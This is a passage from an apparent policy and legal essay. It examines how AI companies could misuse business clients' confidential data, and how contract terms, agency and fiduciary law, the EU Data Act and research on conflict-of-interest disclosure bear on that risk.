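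These promises cover "content", which means what the client submits and what the model sends back. An AI company also learns things outside that definition, such as how many tokens each client buys. If one legal software firm's bill triples in six months, the AI company can tell that lawyers like the firm's product without reading their work. It could follow Sacks's strategy of watching where value is being created with little more than its own invoices.

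An AI provider can learn from usage statistics what clients use its models for. In *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), an automated classifier sorted ChatGPT Enterprise messages by task. More than half of active users did documentation or technical writing, nearly half did technical digital work, and many used ChatGPT for legal, financial or tax work. Chavez reports that OpenAI analysed 17 million messages from 1,764 organisations for this study, along with job titles and the companies' financial results. OpenAI can find out which tasks law firms hand over to AI, whereas each firm's own records cover only its own use. That knowledge would help OpenAI choose which legal product to build.

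It is unclear how far the contracts restrict statistics like these. OpenAI has to process clients' messages to calculate them, but the statistics contain none of the clients' text. Chavez says OpenAI's contract lets it use de-identified, aggregated data to improve its services and add features. In its data processing addendum, OpenAI (2025) promises to process customer data only to deliver the service, but it defines customer data as personal data. A secret paint formula isn't personal data, so this promise doesn't protect it.

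It is also unclear whether the definition of content covers the notes a model writes to itself while working out an answer. Fish (2026) points out in *Alex Karp was right* that AI companies' agreements assign ownership of inputs and outputs but don't mention these "reasoning tokens". If a manufacturer asks why a machine keeps failing, the notes could contain a better description of the fault than either the question or the answer.

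Feedback is a simpler exception. Anthropic may use it without obligation to the client, and OpenAI's 2025 agreement let the company "use and exploit Feedback without restriction or compensation". An engineer who writes that the model's answer was wrong because the alloy cracks above 400 degrees may have given away something her company would have kept secret. Clients also reveal a great deal to the engineers AI companies send to help them, which Semafor says looks "a lot like reconnaissance" to a suspicious observer.

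Anthropic can also change its business terms with 30 days' notice, though not retroactively. In June 2026 it began keeping customers' data from its leading model, Fable, to check for misuse, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*. Anthropic says it does not train on this data, but clients that had arranged for it to keep nothing had to give up either that arrangement or the model.

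A client that proved a breach might still recover little. Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits and limit damages to what the client paid in the previous 12 months. If a firm paid $200,000 in that period and lost $5 million in profits to a product built on its secrets, it could claim at most $200,000, and perhaps much less, unless the law overrode the limit. OpenAI's 2025 agreement, by contrast, allowed claims for lost profits after a breach of confidentiality and lifted the cap for gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

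### Replacement through knowledge acquisition

Dinneen and Vagle (2026), in *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition*, set out the fullest version of Karp's worry. They describe a loop in which an AI company learns from its business clients and uses what it learns to improve its models. Better models make clients more dependent, which leads them to reveal more. Eventually the company knows enough about their industry to compete with them.

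The company could do this covertly, by breaking its contracts or using the gaps in them, or openly, once clients depend on its model so heavily that they accept worse terms. At present it would have to store clients' data until the next round of training. Dinneen and Vagle expect this to become harder to detect if models begin to learn continuously from each conversation, because the company would no longer need to keep the data.

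They say it is unclear whether any AI company is doing this. They also point out that much of what makes a business succeed, such as knowing which supplier answers the phone on a Sunday, may never appear in its prompts. And they accept that better AI products could be worth the loss of some established firms.

In their view, existing American law would offer clients limited help. A trade secret claim needs a specific secret, but what an AI company learns may be spread over millions of messages. Antitrust law is hard to apply because the AI company isn't yet competing with the client while it collects the data, and when it does enter the client's market, it adds a competitor.

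Dinneen and Vagle suggest four remedies:

- Clients could share the data protections they have negotiated without risking antitrust trouble. At present the AI company knows what every client has obtained, and each client knows only its own contract.
- Auditors could examine what AI companies train on.
- A law could forbid AI companies to use what they learn from a client's usage without its express consent. American telephone companies already work under a similar rule about customers' call data.
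- Courts could award damages set by law, so that breaking a promise costs more than a year's fees.

The legal duty is the most useful of these, because it could cover inferences and statistics as well as text. Clients can't see a breach, so the duty would need auditing. Dinneen and Vagle also want contracts to list what an AI company may do with client information and forbid everything else. OpenAI's clause already does this for content, so the harder task is to widen what the clause protects. Dinneen and Vagle's example of a permitted use is counting the tokens a model generates. That is reasonable for billing, but a contract should also keep the counts from the people who decide which products to build.

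### A rule against discrimination

Brookings is more concerned with access. It thinks banning AI companies from making applications would be a mistake, because they are skilled at making them. Instead it supports a proposal from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group, to forbid unreasonable discrimination between customers in similar situations.

Under such a rule, Anthropic would have had to explain why Windsurf lost Claude while Cursor kept it. It could have answered that a firm OpenAI was about to buy was in a different situation from an independent one, and a regulator might have agreed. The rule would help more if an AI company cut off a successful independent app and kept supplying weaker ones.

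The effect of a non-discrimination rule would depend largely on whether it counted the AI company's own app as a customer. If it didn't, the company could, for example, give its own app each new model three months before any outside firm, as long as it treated all outside firms the same. The rule would also do nothing about confidential data, because a company can study all its clients without discriminating between them. The Lawfare article by Dinneen and Vagle has the opposite gap, since none of its four remedies would have kept Windsurf connected. Brookings doubts that Congress will adopt a non-discrimination rule in the current political climate.

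### Can clients simply switch?

Both proposals are less urgent if clients can easily move to another model. Narayanan and Kapur think switching costs are minimal for businesses that buy only the use of a model, because software can route the same request to any of several suppliers. An app that loses Claude can turn to OpenAI or Google. Brookings accepts that switching might defeat an attempt to shut out a rival.

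Businesses have few alternatives, however. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received almost 90% of business spending on models at the end of 2025, and all three restrict the use of their models to compete with them while selling their own applications. The main alternative is an *open-weight* model, which a business can download and run on its own computers. The investor Martin Casado estimated an 80% chance that a start-up seeking money from his firm was using a Chinese open-weight model.

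Switching also gets harder once an assistant has accumulated a company's documents, conversations and ways of working. Narayanan and Kapur give the example of Claude Tag, launched in June 2026, which works more like a member of staff than a tool. They write that a company that can't move the information such an assistant has accumulated elsewhere has hired an employee it effectively cannot fire.

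Being able to switch suppliers easily protects a client better from being cut off than from misuse of its data. A client that loses access knows at once and can look for another supplier, but one whose know-how has helped to build a competing product may never find out, and leaving wouldn't take the knowledge back. Narayanan and Kapur add that an AI company would need only one willing client in each industry to start learning from that industry. If one insurer accepts a discount for letting the company train on its claims decisions, the other insurers face a better-informed competitor however carefully they guard their own files. Farmers face the same difficulty when a neighbour's records reveal what they would pay.

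### How large customers protect themselves

Some large companies now limit which models their employees may use and for which tasks. Tom's Hardware, citing a report by The Information, names Nvidia and Palantir among them. Others have demanded assurances about how AI companies handle their data. Large customers can often negotiate better terms than the published ones. Dinneen and Vagle report that AI companies have tended to offer a client better protection once it learns what others have obtained. A small firm that accepts the standard contract online has no such leverage.

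A business that runs an open-weight model itself keeps its data in-house, but it has to pay for hardware and staff, and the model sometimes performs worse. Palantir recommends that institutions control their own model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. *狂喷大模型巨头*, by 赵, describes a statement in which Palantir warned that anyone else who controls the weights can take a company's competitive advantage. Palantir would profit if businesses took this advice.

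Open models appear to be gaining ground. Semafor reported in July that the share of tokens going to the Chinese company DeepSeek's models had doubled in six months on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. But customers who use a model through such a service still send their data to someone else's computers, so price probably explains more of this growth than secrecy does. Brookings found in March that large companies' own developers made little use of Chinese models.

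Many companies keep using AI models despite their doubts. Will Wilson, who runs the software-testing company Antithesis, told Semafor that businesses have to use these products "to stay in the race", and that it was uncomfortable to send their intellectual property to somebody who might be trying to replace them. He also said he was not scared of Anthropic and loved its latest model.

### Charging for results

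One response to Karp's complaint about worthless tokens would be to charge clients only when the AI produces something useful. An AI company could take a fee for each customer complaint its AI resolves, a percentage of the money it saves the client, or a share of the income from a drug it helps discover. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has said that revenue should "scale with the value of intelligence". Narayanan and Kapur think this kind of pricing is unlikely to spread soon, because AI companies can't yet measure their clients' results well enough.

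Suppose a retailer's AI assistant resolves 60,000 complaints a month that would have cost $6 each in staff time. The retailer saves $360,000, and an AI company that charges 20% of the savings would receive $72,000. To check that figure, the AI company has to know what the retailer pays its staff and how many complaints they would have handled without the assistant. If the retailer claims that a complaint costs only $4, the fee falls to $48,000, so the AI company has good reason to ask for the payroll records.

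A fee per complaint needs less information but is easier to manipulate. The retailer can put three problems into one complaint, and the AI company can close complaints without solving them. To charge for helping develop a drug, the AI company would need to follow the research for years and agree with the client on how much its model contributed. It would also learn about failed experiments, which are among the things a drug company most wants to hide from competitors.

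The information an AI company uses to set a fair fee can also help it charge a higher one. Once the AI company knows that it saves the retailer $360,000 a month, it knows the most the retailer would pay. After learning this about 200 retailers, it could estimate the most the next one would pay before negotiations began, and it would know which parts of retailing were the most profitable to enter.

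But an AI company has more to lose by replacing its clients if it takes a large enough share of their income. In the same way, the marketplace's high fee gave it a reason not to compete with its sellers.

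## What does the law require of an adviser with many clients?

A business that sends its records to an AI company relies mostly on the promises in its contract. Older law protects some clients even if they never negotiated for that protection. Judges developed this law in disputes over estate agents, solicitors, brokers and accountants, who also learn things from one client that they could use against that client or pass on to another. Whether it covers an AI provider depends first on what the provider does for its clients.

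### Loyalty and confidence

American courts often rely on the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of the law by an association of judges, lawyers and scholars. It defines an agent as someone who agrees to act on another person's behalf and under that person's control. An agent owes the client a *duty of loyalty*, which means not putting the agent's own interests or a third party's before the client's.

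Several narrower rules follow from this duty. While working for the client, the agent may not compete with the client or help the client's competitors. Under section 8.05, the agent also may not use or pass on the client's confidential information "for the agent's own purposes or those of a third party".

*Disloyal Agents* (DeMott, 2007) describes a law professor who bought a house in Nebraska in 1926. The seller had told her agent the lowest price she would accept, and the professor offered $500 more. The agent gave the seller her minimum and kept the $500. An AI provider that knows the lowest price each of its clients would accept could do the same many times a day.

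The words "or those of a third party" cover a provider that uses one farm's confidential records to improve its advice to another, even if the provider means well. If the provider is the first farm's agent, it needs that farm's consent to do this.

But many advisers are not agents. DeMott, who led the drafting of the *Restatement*, explains that an agent represents the client and can create rights or obligations for him. Stockbrokers do this, while architects and garage mechanics may only provide a service. So a provider whose assistant only answers a farmer's questions about seed probably isn't his agent, but it might be if the assistant orders the seed in his name. The assistant itself can't be the agent because a computer program cannot be one (Kleinberger 2011), so any duties fall on the provider.

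A provider that isn't an agent may still be a fiduciary for another reason, as registered investment advisers are. Or it may owe a duty of confidence without being a fiduciary. Glover (2001) wanted courts to keep this duty separate from fiduciary duties, partly because the law of confidence can apply to computer hackers, whom their victims never chose to trust. A client could still sue a provider for misusing a secret even if the provider denies being a fiduciary.

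### Secret or skill?

Clients expect an adviser to learn from her work. A vet who has treated a thousand herds recognises a disease sooner, and no farmer can demand that she forget what she learned from treating his cows. The case digest *Bolkiah v KPMG (A Firm)* reports that in the 1982 English case *Searle v Celltech*, the court said that courts will usually protect former employees' right to advance in their trade. A Lumen Learning textbook says that a former agent may compete with his old client unless their contract forbids it, but may not use confidential information that he learned in the job.

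What a provider learns from its clients can resemble either professional skill or a secret. Suppose a provider learns from the records of 5,000 farms that corn planted late on heavy clay needs less nitrogen, and that farms with a loan due in March accept about 8% less for their grain. The first finding is much like the experience a vet gains from treating many clients' animals. The second is more like a secret, because it exposes the clients' weaknesses and the provider could find it only in records they supplied in confidence. Yet it contains no single farm's secret, so a farmer who sued would struggle to say what the provider had taken from him.

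The law protects skill because someone like a vet can't earn a living without using what is in her head, whereas a company can keep a database and give up one way of using it. Courts therefore seem to have less reason to treat the second finding as the provider's general skill, at least when the provider uses it against the farms that supplied the data. Section 8.05 also supports looking at the purpose of the use, because it forbids an agent to use confidential information for the agent's own ends. But the leading cases on advisers don't settle the question, since each concerned information about particular people or shares.

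Trade secret law may even favour the provider. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition* (1995) defines a trade secret as any information that a business can use and that is valuable and secret enough to give it an advantage over others. A table of the least that indebted farmers will accept fits that definition well, so the provider could try to claim the table as its secret and refuse to show it to the farmers.

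### When an adviser profits from its position

The leading American case on advisers' conflicts concerned Capital Gains Research Bureau, which sent a monthly investment newsletter to about 5,000 subscribers, who each paid $18 a year. Six times between March and November 1960, the firm bought shares shortly before recommending them as long-term investments. Each time the price rose within days, and the firm sold its shares at a profit. Traders call this practice "scalping", and the firm did not disclose it to its subscribers.

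The lower courts refused to intervene because the SEC had not shown that the firm meant to harm its subscribers or that they had lost money. The US Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Capital Gains Research Bureau, Inc., et al* (1963). It held that scalping operated as a fraud on clients under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, even if the firm sincerely believed the shares were worth buying. An adviser who will profit when clients follow his advice may lean toward that advice without noticing. The SEC study that led to the Act had stressed such "subconscious" motives.

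Congress had wanted to eliminate conflicts of interest "or at least to expose" them, and the SEC sought only the milder remedy, disclosure. The firm could keep buying shares before recommending them if it told its subscribers. The SEC's case against Schwab likewise concerned what the company had failed to tell its clients.

The newsletter profited from knowing what it was about to recommend, so it needed no data about its subscribers. An AI provider can have the same advantage on a much larger scale. If an assistant suggests a small company's shares to 200,000 people and each buys $500 worth, the orders come to $100 million. A provider that bought the shares the day before could make a lot of money.

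English law goes further and makes the agent give up the profit. The UK Supreme Court restated in 2014 that an agent may not profit from his position or put himself where his interest may conflict with his duty. The best-known example is *Phipps v Boardman* (1966), decided by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court.

A family trust owned 8,000 of the 30,000 shares in a struggling textile company. In December 1956 the trust's solicitor, Thomas Boardman, attended the company's annual meeting with Tom Phipps, a member of the family. The meeting convinced them that somebody had to buy control of the company. The trustee who took the lead said he would not consider the trust buying more shares "under any circumstances", so Boardman and Phipps bought them for themselves. While negotiating with the company's chairman as the trust's solicitor, Boardman had obtained confidential information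 that made the purchase attractive.

Tom's brother John sued, and the House of Lords upheld his claim to a share of the profit, even though the trust had turned the shares down and couldn't have made the profit itself. John was entitled to 5/18 of the trust, so he would have received £5,000 of an £18,000 profit. LawProf's *Boardman v Phipps* notes that the court could let the two men keep something for their work.

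Only *informed consent*, meaning agreement from a client who knows the facts that matter to the decision, would have protected Boardman. He did not have it, although one trustee was "only too glad" about the purchase and he had written to the second. The third was over 80 and senile.

The judges disagreed about whether the information Boardman used was property. One, quoted in legalguide.ie's *Agent’s Duties*, treated the confidential information as the trust's property. Another, Lord Upjohn, wrote that "in general, information is not property at all". The rule applies either way, which is helpful for pooled data. It is hard to say who owns a statistic drawn from 5,000 farms, but the provider clearly obtained it through its position as the farms' adviser.

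In *Rukhadze and others v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another* (2025), seven UK Supreme Court judges considered relaxing the rule but kept it.

A rule based on the adviser's profit helps clients who can't prove their own losses, a problem that helped defeat the advertisers' group claim against Google. Suppose a provider uses harvest data from 5,000 farms to buy grain and earns $1 million. If it owed those farms the duty that Boardman owed the trust, it would have to give up the $1 million even if no farmer could show that he would have sold at a better price. An equal split would give each farm $200. But the farms can't use this rule if the provider is not a fiduciary.

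### When clients have opposing interests

An adviser with many clients will often learn something from one that another would want to know. In *Kelly v. Cooper* (1992), the Privy Council, a London court that hears appeals from some British territories, decided whether the adviser has to tell the other client.

Kelly was selling Caliban, his seaside house in Bermuda. His estate agents were also selling Vertigo, the house next door, for a man named Brant. In April 1985 they showed both houses to the American businessman Ross Perot. Brant accepted Perot's offer of $2 million for Vertigo on 22 April, and the same day Perot offered $2.5 million for Caliban. Kelly asked one of the agents whether Perot would go higher. She said she felt he would not, but that Kelly was free to make a counter-offer. She didn't mention Vertigo. Kelly sold, and then discovered that the Perots had bought both houses.

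The Privy Council agreed that the information could have affected the price, because a buyer who wants two neighbouring houses may pay extra for the second. But the agents had learned of the first purchase while working for Brant, and they owed him confidentiality. Kelly knew that estate agents work for many sellers, so his contract implicitly allowed the agents to serve rivals and keep those rivals' secrets. He lost the $200,000 that the trial judge had awarded him, and he owed the agents their $125,000 commission.

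By the same reasoning, a farmer who knows that his provider also advises his neighbours can't demand to see what they were offered for their grain. But the agents in *Kelly* kept Brant's secret and did not use it to buy or sell for themselves, so the case does not support a provider that uses a farmer's confidential records to bargain against him.

*Kelly* also concerned two sellers on the same side of the market. The judges distinguished an earlier case in which insurance brokers had arranged a customer's policy and then worked for the insurers when he made a claim. The brokers got a report on the claim and refused to show it to him. That breached their duty, because nothing in their agreement with him allowed them to work for the other side. A provider that advises both a farmer and the merchant buying his grain is closer to those brokers than to the agents in *Kelly*.

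An adviser that is allowed to serve rivals must still keep their information apart. KPMG, the accounting firm in the House of Lords case *Prince Jefri Bolkiah v. K.P.M.G (A Firm)* (1998), thought it had done so. Between 1996 and 1998, 168 of its people worked for Prince Jefri, the Sultan of Brunei's youngest brother, mostly on a lawsuit. They learned what he owned, where it was and how he held it. Within months of finishing, KPMG agreed to help Brunei's investment agency, which the prince used to chair, trace large sums that had left its funds. The prince was an obvious suspect, and KPMG did not ask for his consent.

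KPMG built an information barrier between the two projects. It chose staff who said they knew nothing confidential about the prince, and gave the London team a locked-off room in a separate building. It used separate servers for the new project and deleted the old project's electronic files from its own servers. Even so, 11 of the roughly 50 people on the new project had done some work for the prince.

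The House of Lords stopped KPMG from continuing. The firm had to show no real risk that the prince's information would reach the new team, and reasonable care was not enough. Lord Millett started from the premise that "unless special measures are taken, information moves within a firm". According to the case digest *Conflicts of Duty with former Client*, the barrier was temporary and inside a single department, between large, changing teams whose members were used to working together. The digest also quotes his stricter rule for current clients. Even with a barrier, a firm can't act for one client while a partner acts against that client, unless both clients consent.

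Judges have accepted barriers in other cases. In the England and Wales High Court's *Young and Irby v. Rhodes and Attwood* (1999), a firm of accountants that was helping investors sue another firm decided to merge with it. The judge said that the crucial question was "will the barriers work?", whether the firm built them before or after the problem arose. He allowed the merger on the condition that, until the lawsuit ended, three accountants who knew the investors' secrets worked in different premises from anyone involved on the other side and had no professional contact with them, though they could still meet socially.

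These cases suggest asking whether an AI provider trains its models on client records. KPMG could delete files but not what its staff remembered. Similarly, if a provider trains a model on a client's records and then uses it to help the client's opponent, separate accounts and servers won't remove what the model learned. But if the provider never trains on the records, and each client's assistant can retrieve only that client's files, the barrier may work better than one between accountants who share a canteen.

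Much also depends on who has the burden of proof. KPMG had to prove that its barrier would work, while in the UnitedHealth case the government had to prove that the merger would harm competition. Clients can't see inside a provider, so they are far better off when the provider has to prove that their data are safe.

### How far can a contract shrink the duty?

The Privy Council held in *Kelly* that an agent's duties depend on the contract. A provider can therefore accept a duty of loyalty and ask the client to permit conduct that would otherwise breach it, or it can avoid taking on the duty.

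The *Restatement* limits the first route, the client's consent. The agent must ask in good faith, deal fairly, and disclose the facts that he knows or should know would affect the client's judgement. The client must also consent to a specific act, or to a type of act that both could expect in the ordinary course of the work. DeMott adds that an open-ended advance consent to disloyalty has no effect.

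A provider that owes this duty might write, "We may use your yields to set the price we charge you for seed, and this may raise your price." This wording describes the type of act and its main danger. Farmers Business Network's licence to use members' data "for our own business purposes" gives almost no detail about either, and would be weak evidence of informed consent if the company were its members' agent.

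Farmers Business Network presents its relationship with members as a commercial one, and OpenAI says that ChatGPT is not a fiduciary. This approach is harder to challenge than relying on clients' consent, because a company that owes no duty of loyalty doesn't need consent to act against its clients' interests. The strict rules on consent therefore protect only clients whose provider has taken on that duty.

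Legal theorists disagree about whether a contract should be able to remove fiduciary duties. Some see these duties as standard terms that the parties would have agreed on if they had unlimited time to negotiate, and therefore as terms they can agree to leave out. DeMott replies that courts treat disloyalty more harshly than an ordinary broken promise, which would be odd if it were only a breach of contract. A disclaimer is weakest where it contradicts what the provider does. If a company's assistant buys and sells in the client's name and on his instructions, a court may not accept a clause denying that it is his agent.

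### A European rule about machines

The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, protects users of connected products whether or not the company holding their data is a fiduciary. Under Article 4(13), reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)68* (2023), the company may use non-personal data from a connected product only under a contract with the user. It may not use those data to gain insights into the user's finances, assets, production methods or use of the product in a way that "could undermine the commercial position of that user". The word "could" means that the user can object before losing money.

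The law's recitals are introductory passages that courts use to interpret it. According to the farm example in DATUREX's *Recital 27* (2023), a company should not use what it knows about a farm's performance to bargain down the price of its produce. It also should not add this information to larger databases, such as databases used to forecast the coming harvest, if that could indirectly hurt the farmer.

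This second example deals directly with knowledge drawn from many clients. A grain merchant who hears early that the harvest is large can lower his offers without knowing anything about any particular farm. The recital covers harvest totals of this kind, unlike the American farm groups' rule on selling data.

The Data Act is less clear about the prices farmers pay. Article 4(13) protects the user on "the markets in which the user is active", and a farmer is active in the seed market as a buyer. But both farm examples in the recital concern the crops farmers sell. Article 4(13) still seems to cover exploiting a customer as well as competing with one, whereas Article 6(2) of the Digital Markets Act clearly covers only competition.

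Contracts have much less power under the Data Act than they had in *Kelly*. A term that reduces the user's rights to his disadvantage does not bind him. The Act has a similar ban protecting companies that receive machine data at a user's request, but they can permit the forbidden use as long as they can easily withdraw permission. Article 4(13) gives users no such option, which suggests that they can't waive the protection. A European version of Bayer's pricing trial might therefore be open to challenge if it left farmers worse off, even if they had signed a separate data policy.

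The ban has several limits:

- It covers connected products, such as tractors, and the digital services that work with them. A seed invoice that a farmer uploads himself falls outside it.
- It covers only non-personal data. Records of when a particular farmer drove his tractor may be personal data, which come under data protection law.
- It covers data that the machine or its service generates, and not everything a company later infers from them. The company may not use yield readings to work out, to the farmer's harm, that he will be short of cash in March. But if it made that prediction for a harmless purpose and later used it in a negotiation, it could argue that it was no longer using the machine's data.
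- It generally exempts manufacturers and service providers with fewer than 50 employees and a small turnover, unless they belong to a larger group or work as subcontractors.

An independent adviser faces a looser rule. If a farmer asks his tractor's manufacturer to send his data to an adviser, the adviser may use the data only for purposes agreed with the farmer. The Act does not separately ban the adviser from using the data to undermine the farmer, so the farmer's protection depends largely on how broadly the adviser words the agreed purposes.

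The Data Act covers some assistants but not most of what people tell them. It includes "virtual assistants insofar as they interact with a connected product". In Europe, that would probably cover an assistant like Deere's JD when it works with data from a combine. The Act would protect a farmer's yield readings, but not a message he types to a general chatbot saying that his loan is due on Friday and he would take $4.00 a bushel. A grain buyer could learn much more from that message than from the readings.

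The European Commission proposed amending the Data Act in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal mainly concerned trade secrets, public bodies' access to data, and switching between cloud services. Everything above is based on Article 4(13) as adopted in 2023, so a company relying on that article should check its current wording.

### Should AI providers be fiduciaries?

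Courts don't treat a company as a fiduciary merely because its customers confide in it. In a 2025 UK Supreme Court case, car dealers had collected customers' financial details and passed them to lenders to arrange loans. The court decided that the dealers owed customers no duty of loyalty, because they were selling cars on their own account. An AI company that sells subscriptions could make a similar argument.

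The law professor Jack Balkin argued in 2016 that legislators or courts should treat online companies as "information fiduciaries". Doctors and lawyers owe special duties because their clients have to reveal sensitive information, can't judge how the professional uses it, and have been invited to trust them. Balkin argued that the same is true of people who use large online services, so these companies should owe them duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. The duties would be lighter than a doctor's. A map service could still show advertisements, but it could not send drivers on a longer route because a restaurant had paid it to.

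Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in 2019 that a fiduciary duty to users would conflict with directors' duty to shareholders. Under American company law, directors are expected to serve shareholders. If a company earns its money by capturing users' attention and exploiting their data, loyalty to users would cost its shareholders money. A doctor doesn't normally face this conflict with every patient. Khan and Pozen expected courts to resolve it by making the duty to users very weak. They also feared that the flattering label of "fiduciary" would distract legislators from stronger measures, such as changing how these companies make money or breaking them up.

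Balkin's best answer is that directors have to obey the law while they pursue profits. If a statute required loyalty to users, shareholders would have no more right to profits from disloyalty than to profits from illegal dumping. This deals with the legal conflict but not the financial one, because a company can still gain by breaking a vague duty in ways its users can't see. Subscriptions reduce the temptation, since the company doesn't have to sell its users' attention, but a provider that also sells seed or trades grain has other reasons to exploit them.

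Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, also law professors, argue that people can't read and weigh the terms of every service they use, so a click on "I agree" is a poor reason to let a company do what it likes. They want legislators to impose a duty of loyalty that applies whatever the user clicked. It would forbid companies to handle data or design products in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. They answer the objection that "best interests" is vague by saying that legislators can add specific rules for the riskiest practices, such as personalisation.

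The duty to serve each client's best interest is even vaguer when clients compete. A farmer may be best served by keeping his planting method secret, while his neighbours would be best served by learning it, so a provider cannot fully serve them all. A duty of loyalty is easier to apply when the provider itself stands to gain. For example, it can forbid the provider to use a farmer's records to charge him more for seed.

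Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues more narrowly that a company is a fiduciary when it provides an assistant that people use over weeks or months. The company controls how the assistant behaves and what it remembers, and users come to rely on it without being able to check whether it works in their interest. Lange accepts that this isn't sufficient, since employers have similar power over their workers without being fiduciaries. The company is a fiduciary because it also undertakes to act for the user, by designing an assistant that appears attentive to her interests and invites her to rely on it.

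On this view, the undertaking is stronger when the company builds the assistant for sensitive advice, invites users to disclose a lot, and expects them to keep coming back. An ordinary assistant could qualify if someone has used it for months and told it about her life. The company would then owe her loyalty, competent care, good faith when it changes the product, and candour about facts she needs to know. These duties are separate from any loyalty the company might train into the assistant.

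Lange agrees with the Supreme Court in *Capital Gains* that a conflict can be wrong even if nobody loses money. As under the SEC's withdrawn proposal, the company would have to eliminate the conflict or neutralise it, for example by separating the team that tries to increase use of the assistant from the team that shapes its answers. Lange adds that if the company can do neither, it must stop the activity.

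The most doubtful step is showing that the provider has undertaken to act in the client's interests. The UK Supreme Court treated car dealers as sellers, even though they too are attentive and invite trust. Under the Privy Council's approach, a fiduciary duty also has to fit the contract, which may say that there is none. Lange replies that courts can look at how the relationship actually works, and that an undertaking can bind a company even where its terms deny it. Lange's argument seems more persuasive for an assistant that connects to a user's bank accounts and tells her each month what to do with her money than for one that looks up seed prices.

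Lange considers one user and one company, and leaves conflicts between users for later work. But the duty of care would require the company to learn from its users collectively. Some harms develop too slowly for any one user to notice, so Lange wants companies to monitor large numbers of conversations for signs of these harms. A company might discover, for instance, that users with a certain pattern of debts tend to miss payments after following the assistant's advice, and could then correct that advice. Lange acknowledges that observing users more closely also gives the company power over them.

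## Does telling clients about a conflict of interest protect them?

American law often lets an adviser keep a conflict of interest if the adviser tells the client about it, as the *Capital Gains* and Schwab cases showed. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every conflict-of-interest policy relies at least partly on disclosure. Advisers tend to like disclosure because it lets them carry on much as before.

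Disclosure protects a client only if he reads it, understands how the conflict might affect the advice, corrects for it by about the right amount, and can go elsewhere if he has to. Correcting by the right amount is hard. Suppose an adviser says its own seed will yield eight more bushels an acre than a rival's, and adds that it earns a commission on the seed. The farmer now knows that eight may be too high, but the true figure could be six, two or zero.

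### The jars of coins

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether people can make this kind of correction. Cain's dissertation of the same name gives the full results. In the experiment, 147 students acted as either advisers or clients. Clients guessed the value of six jars of coins, which held between $10.01 and $27.06, after seeing each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Advisers could examine each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for a client.

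A client earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, and 50 cents less for each further 50 cents of error. Some advisers were paid on the same scale, so they wanted the client to be right. The others earned more the higher the client guessed, up to $5.50 if the guess was more than $5 too high. The clients of half of these advisers saw a disclosure of the conflict in large bold type just below the adviser's suggestion.

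The jars held $18.16 on average. The table gives the averages for each group.

| | Shared interest | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Client's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of client's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Client's earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per jar | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

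Advisers exaggerated more when the client knew about the conflict. Their suggestions were $3.32 above their own private estimates when the conflict was hidden and $7.10 above when it was disclosed. Clients discounted the advice by about $2.50 more after a disclosure, but the advice had risen by $4. Clients' average guess was almost exactly right, but this helped them little because some discounted far too much and others hardly at all. The increase in their errors was statistically significant, while the changes in earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

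Cain and colleagues give two reasons for the exaggeration. An adviser who expects the client to discount his advice may inflate it to compensate. He may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which psychologists call *moral licensing*. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011) reports later experiments by the same researchers on both mechanisms.

Clients discount too little partly because a number is hard to ignore once they have heard it. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States. They first saw a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some read that its source was a person trying to make them answer too high, or too low. Others read only that the source "may have been trying" to influence them one way or another. None of the warnings made a significant difference.

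People in the jar experiment tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice. Cain and colleagues therefore ran a second version with 261 people and the sale prices of four houses near the university. Each client kept the same adviser for four rounds, and the adviser had to write out the disclosure by hand. Advisers with no conflict suggested about $204,000 on average, those with a hidden conflict $236,137, and those with a disclosed conflict $255,394. This time clients discounted the advice significantly, and in the right direction, but Cain reports that disclosure affected earnings in much the same way as before.

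### Following advice they don't trust

The clients in these experiments never met their advisers, but when the two meet face to face, a disclosure can also sound like a request for a favour. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain paired 240 people in Pittsburgh. The client in each pair chose between two lotteries, and both people could see all the prizes. Lottery A was plainly better, and 98% of people in an earlier test had preferred it. But most of the advisers would win a prize only if the client chose B.

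When these advisers disclosed their conflict of interest, 76% of clients chose B, the worse lottery, compared with 42% when they didn't. The advice had barely changed. Clients who heard the disclosure trusted the advice less, but they felt more uncomfortable rejecting it and more pressured to help the adviser. When the top prize was raised from $20 to $50, 75% of clients still chose the worse lottery after a disclosure, compared with 30% without one.

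Sah and colleagues tried several ways of relieving this pressure. When the experimenters told clients about the conflict privately, 53% chose the worse lottery, compared with 75% who heard about it from the adviser. In another experiment, clients chose in front of the adviser and could change their minds after he left. The share choosing the worse lottery fell from 71% to 41%, close to the 42% among clients who decided in private from the start. But among clients who decided in private and heard no disclosure, only 12% chose the worse lottery, so privacy reduced the pressure but left much of it.

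In *Insinuation Anxiety* (2018), the same researchers add that clients worry that rejecting advice after a disclosure will look like accusing the adviser of dishonesty. Sah (2023) explains in *The paradox of disclosure* that a disclosure can also raise trust by making the adviser look like an expert. A farmer who reads that his adviser also sells seed may conclude that the adviser must know a lot about seed.

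A farmer who reads an AI assistant's answer alone probably feels less of this pressure than one talking to a company agronomist. He may also care less about a company's commission than about a stranger's prize. The experiments used human advisers, so they can't show how much pressure he would feel from an AI assistant.

### When disclosure changes the adviser

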